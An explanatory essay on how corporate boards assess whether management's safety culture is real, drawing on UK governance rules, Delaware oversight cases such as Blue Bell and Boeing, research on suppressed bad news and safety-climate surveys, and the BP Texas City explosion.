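# How corporate boards judge whether management's safety culture is real

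## What a board is asked to judge and how little of it directors see

A board of directors, often about ten people, holds final authority over a company. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the strategy and budget, and answers to shareholders for how managers run the business. Where the company's work can injure or kill, as in aviation, oil, mining and hospitals, directors also have the harder task of judging whether people in the company work safely on an ordinary day, when no director is present. The boards of companies that build the most capable AI systems now face the same task, with much less history to learn from.

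Most of what directors know about safety comes from the executives whose handling of it they are trying to judge. A board therefore needs a way to tell whether the company handles danger well or only says it does.

### Who sits on a board

Executive directors are managers of the company who also sit on its board. The chief executive nearly always has a seat, and in Britain the finance director usually does too. Non-executive directors, whom Americans call outside directors, have no management job there. They attend a few meetings a year, read papers that management has prepared, and spend the rest of their time on other work. Their distance from management makes them valuable because they can vote against the chief executive without risking their careers.

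British listed companies report against the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), written by a regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). Under the code, at least half the board, excluding the chair, should be non-executives whom the board considers independent. Employment by the company within the past five years counts against a director's independence, as do close family ties to its senior people and more than nine years on the board.

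These independence tests guard against loyalty to management, but they also make it harder for a board to judge safety. The people who know how a night shift really runs have usually worked there recently, and recent employment counts against a director's independence. Many non-executives have never done the work they oversee.

Boards hand much of their work to committees, small groups of directors who study one subject and report back to the full board. The FRC asks for an audit committee of at least three independent non-executives (two in smaller companies) to oversee the accounts and the auditors. It also asks for a nomination committee to lead the search for new directors. Companies in hazardous industries often choose to add a safety committee. Its members see more than other directors do, though much of it still comes from management.

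### Safety culture, safety climate and Schein's three levels

The term "safety culture" comes from the inquiries into the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in its first report on the accident that year and formally defined it in 1991. At first the group put most of the blame on the operators, who had switched off protective systems during a test. In 1992 it revised that account, giving more weight to flaws in the reactor's design and finding a poor safety culture among the designers and regulators as well as at the plant.

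For a board, safety culture means the shared habits and assumptions that shape how an organisation treats danger in daily work, whatever its written policies. Safety climate is a narrower term for what employees report, usually in a survey, about how much safety counts where they work. A company can measure its climate in a fortnight, but its culture shows mainly in what people do, especially when the safe course is slow or expensive, and directors are rarely there to see it.

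Edgar Schein, an American organisational psychologist, gave the standard account of why culture is so hard to see. He divided culture into three levels: visible artefacts, stated values and underlying assumptions. In an imaginary oil refinery, every worker carries a card authorising them to stop any job that looks unsafe. The card is an artefact, which a visitor can see. The stated value is that anyone may stop a job and nobody will suffer for doing so, which managers repeat and may well believe.

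The underlying assumption is what the crew takes for granted, often without putting it into words. Two refineries may have the same card and the same speech from the manager. In one, the crew may assume that stoppages are normal and that a supervisor will thank whoever calls one. In the other, they may assume that a worker who stops a job on the eve of a delivery will get the worst shifts next month. A director who tours both on a quiet day will probably see no difference, because the assumption only shows when someone has a reason to use the card and must decide whether to. So a board that wants to know whether the culture is real has to judge the level it is least likely to observe.

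### The duty in Britain and in Delaware

The FRC's code covers companies listed in the main categories of the London market. Companies must "comply or explain", which means they follow each provision or tell shareholders why they have not. The 2018 edition strengthened the board's responsibility for culture, according to a briefing by the Chartered IIA (2024), the internal auditors' professional body. Under the current edition, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2025, boards should "assess and monitor culture and how the desired culture has been embedded". The requirement to assess how culture has been embedded is new, according to the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024 Key Changes*. If a board finds behaviour in the business out of line with the company's purpose, values and strategy, it should seek assurance that management has corrected it, and the annual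 report should explain what action the board took.

The addition matters because it directs the board towards Schein's deepest level. Finding out whether a culture has taken hold on the refinery floor is harder than announcing it. But the provision concerns culture in general, and it does not mention safety or set a method.

The FRC's optional *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) offers directors some methods. It lists signs of trouble, including a dominant chief executive, a lack of access to information and fear of speaking up. It also suggests sources of insight, such as near misses, exit interviews, whistleblowing reports and the company's use of non-disclosure agreements. Much of this is sensible, but the FRC expects the chief executive both to drive the embedding of the culture and to keep the board informed of progress, so the board relies on the chief executive for an account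 of the chief executive's own work. As a remedy, the guidance suggests only that boards "might seek periodic assurance" from inside the company or outside it. As regulator, the FRC reviews a random sample of 100 companies' reports against the code each year, but it assesses the quality of the reporting rather than the culture itself, and the two may have little to do with each other.

In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing in their duty of oversight. That duty is to make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system for the company's central risks and to heed its warnings. Lawyers call these suits Caremark claims, after a 1996 decision of the state's Court of Chancery. To win, shareholders must show bad faith, which they can do by proving that the directors either set up no reporting system at all or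 had one and knowingly failed to monitor it.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), written by Chief Justice Strine, Delaware's Supreme Court sharpened the standard by allowing a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries to proceed. Blue Bell made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 its products were contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and eight people fell ill, three of whom died. According to the shareholder's complaint, which the court had to read in his favour at that stage, inspectors had been finding dripping condensation and open containers of ingredients in the plants since 2009, and ten tests for listeria came back positive in 2014 alone.

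Management had those results, but none of them appear in the minutes of that year's board meetings. The directors did hear in September 2014 that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule required managers to pass safety reports upward.

The directors argued that regulators inspected the plants, employees had safety manuals and managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Court of Chancery had accepted this and dismissed the case, reasoning that the shareholder was complaining about how well the controls worked, when the duty covers only whether controls exist. Strine concluded that none of this gave the board its own means of learning about food safety, which he called "mission critical" for a company with a single product. He reasoned that complying with food regulations was management's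 work, and that managers talk about operations at every company's board meetings.

Even so, the ruling requires little of directors. They must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to put a reasonable system in place, and Strine stressed that the court was not examining how well such a system worked. He cited earlier suits that had failed despite grave harm. In one, General Motors customers had died, but the company had a system for reporting risk to the board, and shareholders could argue only that it should have been better. A board with a safety committee and a regular safety report has probably met this duty, even if the report is misleading and the directors believe it in good faith.

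The Blue Bell story also remains a set of allegations. In February 2026 it became the first Caremark claim to go to trial. The former chief executive, Paul Kruse, testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met every month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). When the trial ended in March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) rated a win for the directors highly probable, although the testimony had raised doubts in court about the company's reporting system. Even if the board did meet monthly, that is hardly reassuring, because the complaint cites minutes from January, February, March and April 2014, none of which mention listeria.

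Judges have remained cautious since *Marchand*. The law firm Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) reports that several Caremark claims survived a first challenge in the two years after that ruling, but that the Court of Chancery has dismissed a number of such claims since 2023, including one against Boeing's directors over a panel that blew out of an airliner in flight. Executives who withhold information from a board also run a legal risk. Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al* summarises a 2025 case in which the court let a claim proceed against the chief executive and another officer of the drug maker Teligent, who allegedly knew of compliance problems with the US Food and Drug Administration and failed to report them to the board.

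Britain asks directors to make a real judgement about culture and leaves investors to object if that judgement is poor. Delaware can hold directors personally liable for making no effort, but almost never for reaching a wrong conclusion. A board could meet both standards and still be badly mistaken about how the company's people work.

### How far down directors can see

The best-known evidence on what directors think they know is a 2017 poll of 587 directors by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), the American directors' membership body. Governance Intelligence's *Boards lack awareness of overall company culture, research suggests* (2017) reported that the directors' confidence fell steeply when they were asked about lower levels of the company.

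| Part of the company | Directors who said they understood its culture well |
|---|---|
| Tone at the top | 87% |
| Mood in the middle | 35% |
| Culture at lower levels | 18% |

The figures are nine years old, and they measure directors' confidence rather than their knowledge. Some of the 18% may have been wrong about their own shop floors. The 87% deserves at least as much suspicion, since "the top" consists of the executives whom directors meet, and executives are most careful in front of the board. Still, the order of the three figures is easy to believe, and it is uncomfortable for safety because the people who clean the pipes and tighten the bolts are mostly at the levels that four in five directors did not claim to understand well.

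NACD also asked what directors did to find out. Forty-one per cent said they held confidential discussions with lower-level managers, 47% reviewed the results of employee surveys on subjects such as compliance and ethics, and 48% visited operating sites. NACD's research director, Friso van der Oord, said these methods give a more objective picture and regretted that fewer than half of directors used each one. But the methods also seem to have limits. If the same directors answered both questions, at least 30% of them visited sites and still did not claim a good understanding of the culture at lower levels. The visits may have been too short or too well prepared. Or those directors may have seen enough to know how much they were missing, which would be a better sign than a colleague's claim to understand the culture well.

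An NACD (2017) commission on culture held, however, that independence helps directors judge culture, because managers are so immersed in the company that they stop noticing its habits. One commissioner spoke of managers "breathing their own exhaust". Schein's account partly supports this, because people find it hardest to see the assumptions they share, and a newcomer who has served at several companies may immediately notice what insiders no longer question. But this advantage only counts if the newcomer gets close enough to the work to notice anything, and it is of little use when reading slides that management has drafted.

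Directors have a fairly settled range of ways to look more closely at safety culture. They can read management's reports, study employee surveys and safety indicators, and use their own intuition. They also have to decide how far to trust the chief executive's account. They can visit sites and talk informally with workers, or ask someone who does not answer to the managers concerned to check whether a stated safety practice is actually followed. A panel of directors and advisers, reported in ICAEW's *The role of the Board in shaping culture* (2026), advised boards to combine several of these methods and to distrust any single measure of culture. Nearly every board begins with management's reports, because they arrive before each meeting whether or not a director has asked for them.

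## What management reports tell the board and what they leave out

Directors receive management's reports in the board pack, the set of papers for each meeting. Safety may fill a few of its pages, and several people have decided what belongs there before a director reads them. This selection and softening of information on its way to the board is the management filter. Some filtering is unavoidable because neither a chief executive nor a part-time director can read every inspection sheet from every plant. But the people who shorten the reports are often the people whose work the reports describe, so they have reasons to cut some things before others.

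### One warning on its way to the board

An engineer at the imaginary oil refinery tests six relief valves, which open to let gas out before a vessel bursts, and two stick. She thinks the unit should stop until somebody replaces them.

Whether a warning is reported depends first on who does the test. A colleague who had watched valves stick for years might have seen nothing worth reporting. This engineer does report it, but the form has a space for each valve's number and a box for pass or fail, and no space for her opinion that the unit should stop, so only the test results are passed on.

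Her manager then writes a monthly page for the head of the site. He has forty items to fit on it, so he describes the valves, accurately, as "relief-valve maintenance behind schedule, replacement plan in place". He is also writing for a reader who wants the unit to keep running, and he may remember more of what suits that reader. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) describe an earlier experiment in which people read arguments for and against a lower voting age, expecting to use them in a speech contest whose sponsor favoured one side. A week later they remembered more of the points that suited the sponsor. Manis and colleagues thought something else might partly explain this result, and a manager has notes to work from. Still, selective memory is one way a manager could slant a summary without meaning to deceive.

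At head office, a safety team combines the refinery's figures with those from the company's other plants. Engineers across the company tested 1,200 valves and 24 failed, a pass rate of 98%. The engineer's unit had a pass rate of 67%, which no longer appears anywhere.

Executives edit the draft next. They may cut "behind schedule" because the work has since caught up, or because the page already has two amber items and a third would prompt questions the meeting has no time for. Lawyers may object to a phrase that would look bad in a lawsuit. The board receives a report with a green mark beside "valve testing: 98% passed".

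The head of safety presents the page in five minutes, and the company secretary writes in the minutes that the board noted the report. Nobody has lied, but no director could have guessed that an engineer wanted to shut down a unit. Someone who later reads the minutes also cannot tell whether any director asked about the valves, which can hurt the directors in court. The law firm Weil noted in *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) that the judge in the Boeing case looked at what the board had failed to do "or at least did not document doing".

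### Why people hold bad news back

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named people's reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Mum Effect*, participants in a 1973 laboratory study by Tesser, Rosen and Waranch passed on good news more completely and more spontaneously than bad news. Incomplete reporting probably matters more to a board than outright silence, because a director is much less likely to notice a missing paragraph than a missing report.

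The motive for withholding bad news also matters, because it affects what a board can do about the problem. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) asked American students to imagine they had glimpsed a close friend's exam mark. In the scenario, the friend needed 75% to graduate on time and asked in person, by text or by email whether the student knew the result. Across the 309 answers analysed, reluctance to tell averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale when the friend had failed and 2.3 when the friend had passed. How the friend asked made no difference. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame did (standardised coefficients of 0.79 and 0.12).

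Dibble's participants only imagined telling a friend about a mark, and nobody could have blamed them for it because the friend had earned it. A refinery manager who reports a fault in his own unit has much more to lose, so fear of blame is probably stronger in a company than it was in this sample. But the result suggests that a promise not to punish people for speaking up would remove only part of their reluctance, because some people also keep quiet to spare a boss they like.

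The MUM effect concerns one messenger and one recipient. In 2000 the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described what happens when much of a workforce stays quiet about the same problem, which they called organisational silence. In their account, it begins with managers who fear criticism and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. These managers keep decisions at the top and give people below few ways to comment. Employees talk to each other, conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous, and stop doing it. The paper is theoretical and contains no measurements, so directors can't use it to judge how common the pattern is. But it implies that they would expect a board pack without bad news both from a safe company and from one where employees have stopped raising problems.

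Even mild reluctance adds up over several levels. Suppose that four levels of management stand between the engineer and the board, and that each passes on 80% of the concerns it receives. Of 100 concerns, 80 get past the first level, 64 past the second, 51 past the third and 41 past the fourth:

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

The board could miss most bad news even if every manager in this chain passed on more than half of what they heard. For 80% of concerns to reach the board, each level would have to pass on about 95%.

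The 80% figure is invented, and real reporting chains will differ. Managers probably pass on serious concerns more often than small ones, although serious concerns can also be more embarrassing to report. In one respect the calculation overstates how much the board learns, because a concern counts as delivered even if it arrives as "98% passed".

A second route to the board, such as a direct line from safety staff, would help. If it carried half of all concerns and failed independently of the first route, which misses 59%, about 70% would reach the board (1 − 0.59 × 0.5). That independence is doubtful, because an engineer who is afraid of her manager may be afraid of the safety office too.

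### What boards receive in practice

The accounting firm Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance, a membership body for company secretaries and in-house lawyers, asked 77 public companies in 2024 how their boards oversee culture. Almost all were large or mid-sized, and just under a third were in energy, resources and industry. The people who answered were mostly company secretaries and lawyers, who know well what goes into a board pack but may know less about what directors make of it. Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance's *Board oversight of culture* (2024) gives these figures for the 57 companies that answered the question about information:

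| What the board or its committee receives to monitor culture | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Results of culture or engagement surveys | 84% |
| Hotline reports and whistleblower complaints | 70% |
| The code of conduct | 65% |
| Staff turnover rates | 56% |
| Findings from investigations | 30% |
| Other feedback from employees, such as exit interviews | 11% |

More boards received survey results than any other kind of information, perhaps because surveys are easy to summarize. More than twice as many boards received the code of conduct as received findings from investigations into how people had behaved. Exit interviews were among the items boards received least often, although people who are leaving have less reason than their colleagues to hold back.

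Boards may once have seen more investigation findings. *Board oversight of culture* (Cooper, Lamm and Morrison, 2024), a commentary on the survey, gives results from a similar question in 2018, when 68% of boards received investigation findings and 58% received culture surveys. The drop from 68% to 30% is large, but it is weak evidence of a trend because the two questions were only similar and 57 companies is a small sample.

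Of the 67 companies that answered a question about responsibility, 48% had not expressly assigned oversight of culture to anyone on the board. Of the 61 that answered a question about agendas, 61% said the full board discussed culture only as needed, and 11% said it never did. Management usually has a lot of influence over the agenda, so it can help decide when a discussion is needed. Of 58 companies, 83% named management as a source of the board's general knowledge about culture, and 14% named outside advisers.

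Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance asked about culture in general, so they would have missed a company that does dangerous work and might send its directors thin reports on culture but very good ones on safety. Shareholders who sued Boeing's directors said the directors had no regular reports on the safety of its aircraft.

### The Boeing shareholder case

In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to tilt the nose up in flight, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that often failed, and in both crashes MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

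Two public pension funds, from New York and Colorado, sued Boeing's directors for failing in their duty of oversight. They had first used their rights as shareholders to obtain more than 44,000 internal documents, so the case gives an unusually close view of what reaches a board. The account below is what the shareholders alleged, because the judge took her facts from their complaint and these documents (Zurn, 2021, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*).

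Before the first MAX crash, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but it never discussed the safety of the MAX from the plane's development to its grounding. The directors' annual "comprehensive view of key Boeing Risks" drew on every business unit but dealt mainly with production and finance. When the board approved the MAX in August 2011, no director asked how larger engines would affect safety, according to three people who were there. Boeing's internal Safety Review Board took safety complaints, but middle managers handled its cases and it had no link to the directors. One director who retired in 2011 had said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

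In the summer of 2018, an engineer and senior manager at the 737 MAX factory in Renton, Washington, wrote to the head of the 737 programme, "All my internal warning bells are going off." He added that for the first time in his life he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing plane. At a meeting, he said he had seen the military shut down larger operations over far less serious problems. The programme head replied, "The military isn't a profit making organization." The engineer retired soon afterwards. Some complaints like his reached senior management, but none reached the board in any form, although his warning was blunt enough to remain clear even in a short summary.

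Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the board about the Lion Air crash a week after it happened. His half-page email ended, "We believe the 737 MAX fleet is safe," and did not mention MCAS. On 12 November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the system from airlines and pilots. A director, Arthur Collins, forwarded a news summary to Muilenburg, who told the board the next day that the article was "categorically false".

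The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, had estimated that the MAX fleet would suffer a fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed MCAS. Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own analysis. Management did not brief the directors on that risk. Muilenburg's notes for a board call on 23 November did explain how MCAS worked and described a planned software "enhancement", but attendance was optional and nobody took minutes.

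In mid-December, the directors held their first formal meeting since the crash. It lasted two days, with five minutes set aside for a list of eight concerns, including the supply problems delaying MAX deliveries, and another five for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February, thirteen days before the second crash, they decided to put off any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished.

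On 15 March Collins proposed giving an entire board meeting to quality. He recalled that meetings at Medtronic, a medical device company, had opened with product safety before anyone talked about money. He also wanted to word the proposal carefully so that the board would not seem to have lost confidence in management. Muilenburg replied that he had already added safety data to his monthly note. The data were counts of lost workdays, injuries and near misses among Boeing's workers, from which a director can learn something about the factory floor but very little about whether the planes are safe to fly.

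The board set up a committee on aircraft safety in April, but more than half of its eighteen fact-finding sessions had only one director present. By the end of the year Muilenburg was receiving detailed weekly reports of safety issues raised by ordinary engineers. He eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the first crash. So safety information seems to have been filtered out before it reached the chief executive, as well as before it reached the board.

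Boeing's directors cited in their defence the audit committee, the risk process, their factory visits, the updates on FAA certification and slides that called safety an "enduring value". Zurn was not persuaded. Management had sent its updates when it chose to, mostly to discuss production, and she called them "one-sided at best and false at worst". On 7 September 2021 she allowed the claim against the directors to proceed on the grounds that they had no system for reporting on aircraft safety and that they had ignored the Lion Air crash as a warning. She dismissed the claim against Boeing's executives and a complaint about Muilenburg's retirement pay. She also treated Collins's email as evidence that the directors had known what they should have been doing.

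Zurn's Boeing ruling, like the Blue Bell ruling, came before any trial. In the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that she had ruled on a "partial record". The parties settled in November 2021, so neither side's version was tested at trial, and the court approved the terms in March 2022 (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). Boeing itself received $237.5 million and agreed to regular safety reports to the board and its safety committee, separate posts of chair and chief executive, and at least three directors who knew aviation, engineering or product safety.

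### What better reports would contain

To keep warnings from getting lost, a board could ask management to attach a few original, unedited reports to its summary. The refinery's directors would have learned more from the engineer's note about two stuck valves than from the 98% figure. People may also be franker in writing than in a presentation. Dibble cites work by Sussman and Sproull, who found in 1999 that people who broke bad news by email did so more thoroughly and with less distortion.

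A board can also ask that whenever management recommends continuing with something hazardous, its paper include either a paragraph from whoever disagreed most or a signed statement that nobody disagreed. Few executives would sign such a statement lightly. Such a paragraph would also have given the engineer a place to state her opinion, which her form did not.

Boards can also hear directly from safety staff. In June 2019 Edmund Giambastiani, the director who chaired Boeing's new committee, proposed that the Safety Review Board's reports go to the audit committee and on to the full board. Boeing later created a safety organisation that investigates employees' anonymous concerns and reports to a board committee as well as to the chief engineer. Deloitte's *Ignoring bad news* summarises research on information technology projects in which the role of the person reporting bad news could determine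 whether anyone acted on it. An anonymous inbox is therefore a weaker channel than a senior safety officer who attends the meeting. But if the chief executive sets that officer's pay and prospects, the officer has much the same incentive as everyone else to filter what the board hears.

The usual objection to more reporting is that directors already have too much to read and would miss the report that matters. Boeing's experience after the settlement is a partial test of this. The board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Directors received risk registers, incident reports and updates on the programme for employees' concerns. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts from the panel to repair some rivets, and had not put the bolts back or recorded the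 removal.

Shareholders sued again, and filled 95 pages of their complaint with reports that they thought should have alarmed the directors. The defence replied that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Zurn quoted the line with approval and dismissed the case in August 2026. She added that treating such thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty would punish directors for good practice. Her ruling concerned bad faith, so it did not settle whether the directors had understood the reports.

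Some of the reports suggest that length was not the only problem. The 2023 compliance report showed that the number of manufacturing steps wrongly signed off as complete had been steady since 2021, and that efforts to reduce it had not yet produced meaningful improvement. The report also described root-cause analysis and new training at length, which Zurn took as a sign that management was dealing with the problem. A director could reasonably have agreed, or could have asked why two years of work had changed so little. Directors also learned from the 2022 and 2023 reports that Boeing had received formal notices from the FAA, but the shareholders could not show that the board knew what the notices were about. The Justice Department later recorded that the FAA had acted against Boeing numerous times since 2019 over its policy on removals, the kind of work that went unrecorded on the plane that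 lost its panel. If those actions were among the notices, directors were getting a much longer board pack than before, but it still didn't tell them that the notices concerned removals.

The new arrangements seem to have made the board respond faster. After the Lion Air crash, the directors took 25 days to hold a call, and it was optional. After the blowout, the safety committee met within a day. A factory inspection, which some of its members planned to join, followed within two weeks.

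The objection that this would give directors too much to read is strongest when a board adds documents without removing any. Five original reports and one dissent might come to ten pages, and they could replace ten pages of coloured charts. It would be better for the company secretary to draw the five reports at random from everything staff had filed, because if management picked them, directors would probably get five well-handled problems.

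## What surveys and safety indicators measure

Directors have good reason to want numbers, because managers can soften a sentence more easily than a figure they have to report the same way every quarter. Most of the boards in Deloitte's survey were already getting some numbers. But the same page of a board pack can contain three different measures, any of which can look good while the work is dangerous. An engagement survey measures whether employees are content and committed to their work. A safety-climate survey measures whether they think safety matters. An incident count records harm, or near harm, that somebody has reported.

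### Questions, scores and averages

Gallup, the American polling company, sells boards a ten-question culture survey that shares many questions with engagement surveys. Employees say whether someone at work encourages their development, whether they have had meaningful feedback in the past week and whether they trust the leadership. None of the questions mentions safety, and the closest is whether employees are confident that their employer would do what is right if they raised a concern about ethics. A refinery crew with a considerate manager could give top marks on all ten questions even if some of the refinery's relief valves were stuck.

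Gallup consulted a small group of directors when it designed the survey. They advised that the chief executive would have to accept it, so it couldn't be "all negative". Executives have a say in which survey the company buys, so management can filter what the board learns before anyone has answered a question.

In safety culture surveys, employees usually rate each statement from one (strongly disagree) to five (strongly agree). The board sees the average rating or the share of people who agreed. An average of three may mean that everyone chose three, or that half the crew chose one and the other half chose five. Directors would want to know the reason for such a split.

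Safety-climate surveys mostly use the same response scale, but they ask about safety policies and practices as workers experience them. A typical statement might be "My supervisor would rather miss a deadline than take a risk." Researchers have never agreed on a standard questionnaire. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) collected 29 questionnaires in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, ranging from 3 questions to 69. Scores from different questionnaires are hard to compare, so a company that changes its survey has trouble measuring new results against old ones.

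Incident counts look more objective. American companies usually report injuries as a rate:

$$\text{injury rate} = \frac{\text{recordable injuries} \times 200{,}000}{\text{hours worked}}$$

The recordable injury rate is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. An injury is generally recordable if it needs more than first aid. A refinery with 20 such injuries in 4 million hours has a rate of 1.0. A death and a cut that needs stitches each add one to the count, so the rate can fall in a year when someone dies.

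An injury rate is a lagging indicator, which counts harm already done. Leading indicators measure conditions that come before harm, such as overdue inspections, untested alarms or long stretches of overtime. Directors can use them to spot danger earlier, but each one depends on a theory of what causes accidents.

An average can hide trouble in any of these measures, as the 98% pass rate hid the stuck valves. If 80% of employees across five equally large refineries agree that managers put safety first, the share could be 80% at each refinery, or 86% at four and 56% at the fifth.

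### How well safety climate predicts accidents

Psychologists have tested safety-climate surveys against accident records for decades. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, pooled many of these studies in a meta-analysis to estimate an overall effect. Beus and colleagues did the same a year later, but separated injuries that happened before a survey from those that happened after it. The correlations below, which both teams corrected for measurement error, are on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to −1 (higher scores always go with fewer accidents).

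| Relationship | Correlation | Results pooled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group's safety climate and its accidents | −0.39 | 13 | Christian and colleagues |
| One person's view of the climate and that person's accidents | −0.14 | 27 | Christian and colleagues |
| One person's job satisfaction and commitment and that person's accidents | −0.17 | 9 | Christian and colleagues |
| A group's safety climate and its later injuries | −0.24 | 11 | Beus and colleagues |
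| A group's injuries and its later safety climate | −0.29 | 10 | Beus and colleagues |

A correlation of −0.39 is respectable for a questionnaire, but it is a poor basis for judging any one crew. If climate and accidents both followed bell curves, about 63% of the groups in the worse half for climate would also be in the worse half for accidents, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of −0.24, the share falls to about 58%.

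Group scores do better than individual ones, probably because one person's answers also reflect mood, temperament and luck, which partly cancel out when a crew's answers are averaged. Scores for whole organisations did as well as scores for work groups when Christian and colleagues compared many organisations (−0.39 against −0.38). But a board has only one company, so it can compare the company's average only with last year's. Scores by site or crew would let directors compare different parts of the company.

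Among individuals, job satisfaction and commitment predicted accidents about as well as safety climate did. Christian and colleagues had no comparable group figure for satisfaction and commitment, so it would be unfair to compare the individual figure of −0.17 with the −0.39 for group safety climate. An engagement score may well carry some information about safety, but a director can't tell from it whether people are unhappy about the valves or about something unrelated to safety, such as the canteen.

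Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted later safety climate scores slightly better than the scores predicted later injuries. They call the difference very small, and an earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke, which mixed group and individual results, found the opposite order. Either way, accidents seem to change how workers answer the survey. A crew that sees a colleague burned will probably rate the company lower afterward, and a year without accidents will probably raise its rating. A board that gets a good climate score alongside a low injury rate may treat them as two separate checks that agree, when the low injury rate has partly produced the good score.

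Surveys also predicted injuries less well the longer researchers went on counting them after the survey. The length of the counting period accounted for 39% of the variation among the 11 results. New equipment, managers and colleagues can all change a crew's habits, so a board that surveys every two years is relying on partly outdated information.

Of the parts of safety climate that surveys measure, workers' view of management's commitment to safety best predicted later injuries. Its correlation with them was −0.30, and it was the only part whose effect held up reliably across studies. Directors who can add only three questions to an engagement survey should probably ask about that commitment. They should leave out questions about how dangerous the job is, which many questionnaires include. Roofers may rate their work as dangerous even if they think their employer manages safety well, and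 Beus and colleagues found that such questions made the link between safety climate and past injuries look stronger than it was.

Ten years after Christian's work, *How Is Safety Climate Formed* (He et al., 2019) described safety climate as "a robust predictor of safety outcomes", citing these two meta-analyses among others, but added that the causes of safety climate were not well established. So a board with a poor score has fairly good evidence that something is wrong and weaker evidence about what to change. Most of the accidents behind these figures were also ordinary ones, such as falls, cuts and strains, so the figures provide much less evidence about explosions.

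### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, flammable material escaped from a processing tower at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, formed a vapour cloud and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP paid for an independent inquiry into its safety culture. The inquiry was led by former secretary of state James Baker, and the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is usually called the Baker Panel. The panel interviewed more than 700 people, surveyed the workforce and sent engineers into BP's five American refineries.

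The panel's central distinction was between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy inside the equipment by preventing leaks, corrosion and excess pressure. The two need different work, so a campaign about handrails and seat belts can cut the injury rate sharply but do nothing to fix a corroded pipe.

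BP had run its personal safety programme well, and its injury rates had improved. Before the explosion, it also used those rates as its main measure of process safety, a practice the panel noted in other companies too. The company "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence that its refineries were controlling the larger hazard, and the panel concluded that this gave it false confidence. Managers had reported the rates accurately, but people higher up used them to judge process safety, which injury rates do not measure.

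The engineers who visited the refineries in 2006 found hazards that the injury rate had not shown. All five refineries had backlogs of overdue inspections on important equipment, and some backlogs included hundreds of items that were years late. At Texas City and two others, known equipment faults had sometimes gone uncorrected for years. At four, including Texas City, pressure could build up between a relief valve and the thin metal disk beneath it, which is meant to burst in an emergency, and BP had not recognised the danger. At every site, some operating and maintenance staff worked in permanent buildings that were close to the process units and could not withstand a blast.

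BP collected some figures on process safety, and some of them went up the company. Each refinery reported its own data, but the company combined them before they formally reached the head of the refining and marketing division, so they no longer showed how any individual refinery was performing. That would have hidden large differences between refineries. The Baker Panel found a very open and trusting atmosphere at Cherry Point in Washington state, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting.

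From 1999 to 2005, a committee of BP's board received annual reports that identified process safety risks and described what management proposed to do about them. Between 2001 and 2003, BP also increased its monitoring of overdue inspections and equipment leaks. Yet the panel found "a substantial gulf" between how well the safety system worked and how well the company thought it worked. The panel did not determine whether executives never received refinery-specific warnings or received them and did not act on them effectively. The directors relied on what management presented to them and had not made sure that management built a system that worked.

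There had also been more direct warnings. Two other fatal incidents had occurred at Texas City in 2004, and BP had not fully applied the lessons of serious incidents at its Grangemouth plant in Scotland in 2000.

The panel did not investigate what caused the explosion, and its engineers sampled the refineries a year later, when everyone knew what to look for, so a director in 2004 may not have known which figures mattered. But overdue inspections are a fairly obvious warning sign, and the backlogs at some refineries were already years old.

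Texas City also shows that climate surveys can miss hazards workers have grown used to, because those workers may honestly report that safety comes first. The panel found apparent complacency about serious process risks at all five refineries and warned that, after long periods without an accident, "People can forget to be afraid." This casts doubt on the claim by Jim Clifton, then Gallup's chairman, that when a company goes wrong, "the employees always know." The panel's own survey partly avoided the problem of complacent answers because it asked specifically about process safety, and interviews and engineering inspections backed it up.

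The panel recommended that BP's board and executives track a combined set of leading and lagging indicators for process safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also called for new indicators and for an additional director with expertise in process safety.

### Why a clean record proves little

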